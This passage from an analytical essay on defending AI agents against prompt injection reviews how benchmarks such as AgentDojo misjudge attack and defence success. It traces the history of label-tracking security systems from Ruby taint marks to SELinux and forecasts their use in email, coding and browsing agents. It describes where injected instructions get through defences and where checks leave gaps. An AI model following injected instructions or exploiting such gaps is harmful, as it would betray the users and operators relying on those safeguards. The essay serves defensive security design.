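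Benchmarks can also make attacks seem more dangerous than they are. Agent Security Bench, another common test, forces the attacker's tools into the agent's toolset. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from about 74% to 9%. In AgentDojo, some injections overwrite information that the task needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent can't complete the task even if it ignores the attack. Some checks are also too strict and fail an agent for sending an extra message along with the right one. Correcting both problems raised an unprotected agent's completion rate under attack from 61% to 72%.

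Benchmark tasks may understate how much strict tracking limits an agent. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it works. Costa and colleagues classed 20 as data-dependent, so the number depends on the definition, but both counts are low.

Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning. The tasks average 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. Nearly all of the ten defences tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. CaMeL, which follows a fixed plan, was among those that greatly reduced the number of tasks completed. Because every task requires replanning, the results probably overstate the loss for an office assistant that mostly does routine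 errands.

### Measurements for a fair test

A fair test would run several versions of the same agent on the same tasks, with the same model. At a minimum, it should include a version with no checks, one that asks before every consequential action, one with a classifier and one with strict labels. For each version, researchers would need to measure:

- **Completion at each number of approvals.** This means the whole TCR@k curve, on a mixture of tasks that resembles real use, including long sessions and tasks that require replanning. The scoring should check whether the agent achieved the user's goal.
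- **Every request the user sees,** including those in failed runs, and the time it takes to answer them. Approvals of single calls and endorsements of whole documents should be counted separately. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, also scores whether requests come at sensible moments, and how many tasks that the agent fails alone can be rescued with a person's help.
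- **How well people review the requests.** Besides planting mistakes, Hsu and colleagues recommend recording how quickly people approve and how often they reject or edit a proposal.
- **Attacks by someone who knows the defence** and can make many attempts. The unprotected agent should face an equally determined attacker, because its losses determine how much a defence can save.
- **Computing cost and running time.**

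An operator could then weigh the results against each other. Per 1,000 tasks, let T be the number completed, A the number of approval requests and S the number of successful attacks, with the subscript 0 for the unguarded agent and 1 for the guarded one. If a completed task is worth v, a request costs c and a successful attack does harm h, the guard is worth having when

(S₀ − S₁) × h > (T₀ − T₁) × v + (A₁ − A₀) × c,

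leaving aside the computing cost. Suppose the guarded agent completes 100 fewer tasks, each worth 10 minutes of someone's time, and makes 200 more requests that take half a minute each. The guard then costs 1,100 minutes, or about 18 hours. If a successful attack would take 200 hours to repair, the guard pays for itself if it prevents more than one attack in about 11,000 tasks.

A benchmark can estimate what share of attacks succeed, but not how many attacks an agent will face, because the benchmark's designers decide which tasks contain an attack. An operator would have to estimate that number from past incidents, or by searching for injected instructions in the emails and web pages its agents read.

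## When sound tools were kept, when they were dropped, and what that predicts for agents

An operator may switch off a safeguard a year after deciding it is worth having. The best evidence on whether label tracking lasts comes from earlier systems that labelled data. In each of them, someone had to keep the labels precise, for example by marking sources, rewriting programs and clearing false alarms. The systems that lasted mostly had one party that did this work and could make everyone else use the result.

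### Ruby's taint mechanism

Ruby copied its taint mechanism from Perl. Programmers called `untaint` after checking a value, and the `$SAFE` setting controlled which operations refused tainted data. Ruby's creator agreed in 2013 to drop the strictest level of `$SAFE`. In *Remove $SAFE*, Maeda reports knowing of only one application that used that level, a diary program whose developer agreed to the change.

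Six years later, in *Remove $SAFE, taint and trust*, Naruse proposed dropping the rest. Naruse wrote that nobody used the mechanism any more, that it had caused several security holes, and that it took a lot of work to maintain. Libraries that handle input had also mostly stopped supporting it. Naruse's example was Rack, the layer between Ruby's web servers and its web applications. Rack passed on the query string from a web address without a taint mark, even though anyone on the internet can write one.

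Naruse's proposal does not mention false alarms. A tracker raises few alarms of any kind when its main source of untrusted data is unlabelled, so Ruby's users had little to complain about and little reason to keep it. Rack's developers would have had to add the labels, and nobody could require them to. Ruby's mechanism also ignored implicit flows, so it was never sound. Its removal is evidence about the effect of missing labels, but it is weak evidence about how many false alarms people tolerate.

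The other maintainers raised few objections. One pointed out that Ruby had to check both strings for taint whenever a program joined them. Another developer admitted to using the taint mark to record which objects had changed. Ruby 2.7 stopped tracking taint but kept the methods, which no longer did anything. Ruby 3.2 removed them (Ruby, 2022). *Ruby 3.2.0 Released* (Naruse, 2022) announced that version on 25 December 2022.

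### Military systems with rising labels

The US military had a strong reason to track secrets and the power to make people do it. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system from the late 1960s, ran at several sites in the Pentagon. When a user created a file, the system gave it the highest classification among the files opened since login, along with all of those files' categories. ADEPT-50 thus applied the conservative merge to a login session, much as the basic agent loop applies it to a conversation.

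Landwehr, in a 1981 survey of formal security models, reports that ADEPT-50's users found it acceptable. This is only weak evidence against the idea that rising labels make a system unusable. The judgement came partly from two people at the company that built the system, one of whom, Clark Weissman, had described its design in *Security Controls In The ADEPT-50 Time-Sharing System*. The label also reset at each login. More importantly, the system was not sound, because a program could still copy secret data into an existing unclassified file.

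Landwehr also warned that if files had needlessly high labels, people would probably downgrade them routinely, which would make a mistaken or malicious downgrade harder to notice. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw among routine prompts, which suggests that the warning was right.

The Bell-LaPadula model of 1973 closed ADEPT-50's gap by forbidding any program to write to a lower level than it had read from. Landwehr concluded that designers then had to either obey the model and severely limit what the system could do, or rely heavily on trusted programs that were exempt from it.

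*Multilevel Security*, a chapter in the third edition of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes how this worked in practice. A program that has read files marked "Secret Crypto" and then opens one marked "Secret Nuclear" can only create files marked "Secret Crypto Nuclear". It can no longer write to its own temporary files, which still have the old label. Most applications needed changes to handle this. Without careful design, everything ended up in the highest compartment, or the system broke into thousands of compartments that could not communicate. An analyst who wanted to cut a Top Secret report down to Secret needed an exempt word processor, and the model didn't cover how to protect that program.

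Some workstations let the labels on documents rise as the user worked. According to the chapter in the second edition, the labels rose "too far too fast" when the designers tracked flows correctly. When the labels rose more slowly, the system missed some flows.

These products declined despite a mandate. The US government published security standards for them in 1985 and retired the standards in 2000, and Anderson writes that multilevel systems have since largely gone out of fashion. Military bases kept the rule against downward flows, but they now enforce it by running a separate, ordinary computer for each level. One-way links carry data upwards, and switches let a person share one keyboard and screen between the computers.

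Britain's Royal Air Force spent ten years and £500 million on a stores system for 80 bases, with one security level for jet fuel and boot polish and another for nuclear bombs. Changing requirements caused much of the expense, so the separation into levels explains at most part of it. By the end, almost all the secret information had stopped changing, so the air force put it on a CD and locked it in a safe.

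A British product called Sybard Suite kept the rising label but dropped the blocking. Users could give their work any label, as long as they confirmed each downgrade in a window that malware could not fake, and the system logged every downgrade. One of the people who wrote the policy told Anderson that the aim was to "make sure we arrest the right person for it". This is a sensible use of imprecise labels when the users are identifiable officials. It would be less useful against a prompt injection, because the log would identify the person whose agent was hijacked rather than the attacker.

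### Labels that programmers had to add

Researchers hoped that decentralised labels, such as Myers and Liskov's, would be more precise because each program could define its own. In *Transparent DIFC* (2022), Liu, Kandikuppa and Bates report "little-to-no adoption in commodity systems" after decades of work. They blame the need to redesign or rewrite every program.

The rewriting was sometimes modest. In *Practical Fine-Grained Information Flow Control Using Laminar*, Porter, Bond and colleagues (2014) added labels to four existing Java applications by changing less than 10% of the code, and the applications ran 5% to 56% slower. That is impressive for a research project, but 10% of a million-line product is 100,000 lines, and its owner would have to pay for changes that few customers had asked for.

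Liu and colleagues tried to remove that work by taking labels from the logs programs already write. When a wiki's log records that Alice has signed in, their system starts labelling the wiki's output as Alice's, and it stops when the log shows another user. An administrator writes the log patterns to look for, so the wiki's developers don't have to do anything. The method assumes the program hasn't been compromised, so it would work for an agent only if code outside the model wrote the log.

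### What survived: SELinux, Windows and Meta

SELinux, which the US National Security Agency developed, gives every program on a Linux machine a type and lists which types of file and service each may use. Android has enforced SELinux rules on all processes since 2014. Google and the phone makers write the rules, and the owner of an ordinary phone has no setting for turning them off.

The record on servers is more mixed. Red Hat ships SELinux with rules that keep a machine's services apart, so that an attacker who takes over the web server doesn't also get the service that looks up internet addresses. For other software, someone has to work out the rules. Anderson's second edition says that people usually monitor a program for some months, write a policy that permits what it did, and then respond to bug reports for another year or so. Administrators can also switch SELinux off, and for years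 they have passed around advice to do so when an application fails. This evidence is anecdotal and doesn't show how many people follow the advice.

SELinux survived partly because it does much less than the systems it replaced. A program's type normally depends on which program it is and how it started, and reading a file doesn't change it. There is no conservative merge in this part of SELinux, so there is no label creep. (SELinux can also enforce military-style levels.)

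Microsoft made the same choice more openly in Windows. Since Vista, Windows has given files and programs a trust level, with the web browser at the lowest, and it stops programs from changing files at a higher level than their own. Ken Biba's full 1975 model also forbids trusted programs to read untrusted files, because they might then act on bad data, but Microsoft dropped that rule. According to Anderson, enforcing the full model would have meant asking users for confirmation even more often.

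LOMAC, an experimental Linux extension, lowered a program's trust level as soon as the program received data from the network. This made ordinary system tasks such as logging awkward, and some programs had to be exempted. LOMAC is probably the closest precedent for an agent whose whole conversation becomes untrusted after it reads one web page.

Meta tracks data as it moves between internal services, using a system called Policy Zones that its engineers described in 2024. The system marks user data with the purposes the company may use it for and checks those marks as the data moves. Teams first run it in a mode that only logs violations, and they can reclassify a flow if the restricted data doesn't reach the result. Meta owns the programs and the databases, and it can order its engineers to fix the labels. Because the account comes from the company that built the system, it is better evidence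 that such tracking is possible than that it takes little effort.

### Who paid for precision and who could require it

| System | Who did the work | Who could require its use | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruby's taint marks | authors of input libraries | nobody | removed |
| Multilevel military systems | operating system and application makers | defence departments | mostly replaced by separate machines |
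| Decentralised labels | application developers | nobody | little use outside research |
| SELinux on Android | Google and phone makers | Google | kept |
| SELinux on servers | Linux vendors and administrators | administrators, who can also turn it off | mixed |
| Meta's Policy Zones | Meta | Meta | in use |
| Astrée on flight software | Airbus and the tool's developers | Airbus | kept |

The pattern is fairly consistent, but the sample is small and not random. Successful systems also attract more resources, so some of the investment may be a result of success rather than a cause. Each condition that might explain the difference is worth checking.

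**A narrow domain** helped Astrée, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tool to be kept. SELinux is used on Android phones, which run millions of different apps. The air force's stores system wasn't kept, even though it served one organisation and had only two levels.

Most of the systems that lasted had a party that could mandate their use. The military cases show that a mandate can't make an awkward system pleasant to use, and that people who had to obey the rule found another way to do so.

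**Labels supplied by the platform** would have helped Ruby, where a single change to Rack could have marked the input of many applications. But Rust programmers have kept the borrow checker even though they write many of the annotations themselves. Shipping labels to everyone also evidently doesn't mean that everyone uses them. By 2007, Sun had built multilevel labels into every copy of its Solaris operating system, for what Anderson called "those knowledgeable enough to use them".

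**Alarms that arrive when someone can act** made a large difference to Facebook's bug finder, but the person also has to be able to tell a good request from a bad one. Windows prompts users at the right moment, when they are about to let a downloaded program change other files. Anderson worried that every installer would ask for this permission, so users would learn to grant it to viruses too.

**Few exceptions that someone can audit** is the weakest of the five predictors of survival. Many Rust packages use `unsafe`, and Sybard put no limit on downgrades. Exceptions affect the value of the guarantee more than whether people keep the tool.

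The history also suggests that sound tools are more likely to be kept if their labels stay fixed when a program reads something. SELinux, the Windows trust levels and the separate military computers all work this way. LOMAC and the workstations let labels rise or fall with each read, and both ran into trouble. Meta's system is an exception, but its owner is unusually powerful. This pattern comes from the same cases it explains, so it needs to be tested on new ones, such as agents.

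### Which agent products track labels in 2026

Microsoft has published the most detail about putting label tracking into agent products, and in its documentation from mid-2026 none of the features it describes is on until someone enables it:

| Product | How to turn label tracking on | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Framework | the developer adds a security configuration | experimental, Python only |
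| GitHub Copilot CLI | the user sets a feature flag | experimental, selected GitHub tools only |
| GitHub's tool server for agents | the user adds a header to the configuration | supplies labels and leaves enforcement to the agent |

Microsoft also says that GitHub's agentic workflows label data in a similar way. By contrast, Anthropic has made the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode the default. People who never open the settings get the default, so the classifier probably protects many more sessions than labels do.

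Agent Framework's defaults, or at least their documentation, became clearer after the launch. The May announcement says that the framework treats unlabelled tools as trusted, whereas Microsoft's documentation says that it treats them as untrusted. The difference matters because trusting unlabelled tools repeats Ruby's problem with Rack. A developer who forgets to label a source gets no alarms from it and may assume it is safe.

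The documentation also offers a dry run, which tracks labels but blocks nothing. It suggests turning enforcement on "once the false-positive rate is acceptable," without specifying a rate. SELinux policies started with months of observation too. But a server program does roughly the same things every month, while an agent's user can ask for something new every day. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an Android developer can choose permissions in advance because an app has a fixed purpose. An agent has no developer who can do this, and its permissions have to change with the request.

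Connecting more tools also takes work. In Microsoft's experimental gateway, each tool on a new server needs a description of its output, a function that computes the labels, and a policy. The history of decentralised labels suggests that most tool makers won't write all of this themselves. Microsoft proposes reducing the work by inferring safe labels from hints they already provide, such as whether a tool only reads data.

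### An enterprise email assistant

Email meets more of the conditions than any other common use of agents. The employer can require the safeguard. The mail server already records who received each message, so it can supply the reader labels automatically. The alarm comes when the agent is about to send something, and the user can usually judge whether, for example, Marco should see Priya's sales figures.

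A single label for the whole session would still require far too many approvals. Suppose an agent answers 30 emails from 30 colleagues, each addressed only to Alex, and replies to each before reading the next. The first reply passes. After the second email, only Alex may read what the agent writes, as in Microsoft's example with Priya and Marco, so the remaining 29 replies all need approval. If the agent handles each email in a separate branch, every reply goes to someone who may already read its contents, so a check on readers blocks none of them. The branches serve the same purpose as the military's separate computers and cost almost nothing.

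Some work will still cross branches, such as a weekly summary of all 30 emails. An approval prompt is more likely to be worth the interruption there, because the summary actually combines what different people wrote.

Based on the cases above, there is perhaps a 60% chance that by the end of 2028, Microsoft or Google will sell businesses an email agent that checks recipients against labels by default. If one of them does, there is about an 85% chance that the agent will keep separate labels for separate threads or tasks. If a product used one label per session, had the check on by default, and most customers kept it on for a year, that would be strong evidence against this reading of the history.

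### A coding agent

Conservative tracking is harder to sustain in coding agents because the user who gets the false alarms can usually turn the safeguard off, and many Claude Code users already do. Coding tasks are also highly data-dependent.

Microsoft's policy for GitHub reduces the problem by using coarse labels that depend only on the repository. Content from a public repository is labeled as public and untrusted, and content from a private one as private and trusted. The policy blocks a post to a public place only if the agent has read both kinds of content, so a developer who works only in private repositories, or only in public ones, never sees an alarm. However, the "trusted" label can be wrong, for example when a colleague pastes a stranger's bug report into a private repository.

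This arrangement fails when the agent can use a shell, because a command can contact almost any server. A sound policy has to treat each command as a public destination unless a sandbox blocks the network. Once an agent has read private code and one public issue, such a policy would stop it from installing a package or running a test that downloads data, both of which are routine for a coding agent. A sandbox with a fixed list of permitted servers avoids this problem in the same way as SELinux, by applying the same rules regardless of what the agent has read.

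There is about a 90% chance that, through the end of 2027, none of Claude Code, GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex will block shell commands by default on the basis of a single session label. The chance that at least one of them will by default check labels on posts from a private repository to a public one in that period is much higher, perhaps 40%.

Predicting that something won't happen is fairly safe, so a better test would compare organisations that have already turned label checks on. If the power to require a tool matters as much as it seems to have in the older cases, teams where an administrator controls the setting should be clearly more likely to still be running the checks six months later than teams where each developer controls it. If both groups keep the checks on at similar rates, that power matters less than it seems.

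### An open-web browsing agent

A general browsing agent meets almost none of the conditions. Its tasks have no natural boundary, and its user is often a consumer whom nobody can compel. Browsers track which site each piece of text came from, but no authority can say which sites deserve trust, and even a trustworthy shop's site may display reviews by strangers.

The trust label also stops being informative once the agent opens its first page. From then on, the rule against untrusted influence amounts to asking for approval before every consequential action. An operator could get the same protection from a plain list of actions that need approval, without tracking anything. Exact tracking wouldn't help much either, because an agent buying the cheapest suitable kettle has to choose it using untrusted information from the shops' pages.

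Fixed compartments look more promising. A browser maker could give the agent one profile without the user's logins for general reading, and another that works only on sites the user has named. Windows similarly protected users from a hijacked browser by limiting what the browser could change. This leaves gaps, because a malicious review on a permitted site could still influence what the agent buys there.

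There is about a 95% chance that, through the end of 2028, no general browsing agent with more than a million users will block purchases and messages by default because of a trust label that covers the whole session. A product that asks before every purchase, regardless of what the agent has read, would not count as a counterexample. If a product did use such a label and most of its users left it on, that would show that rising labels are workable in agents, even though they were not in earlier systems.
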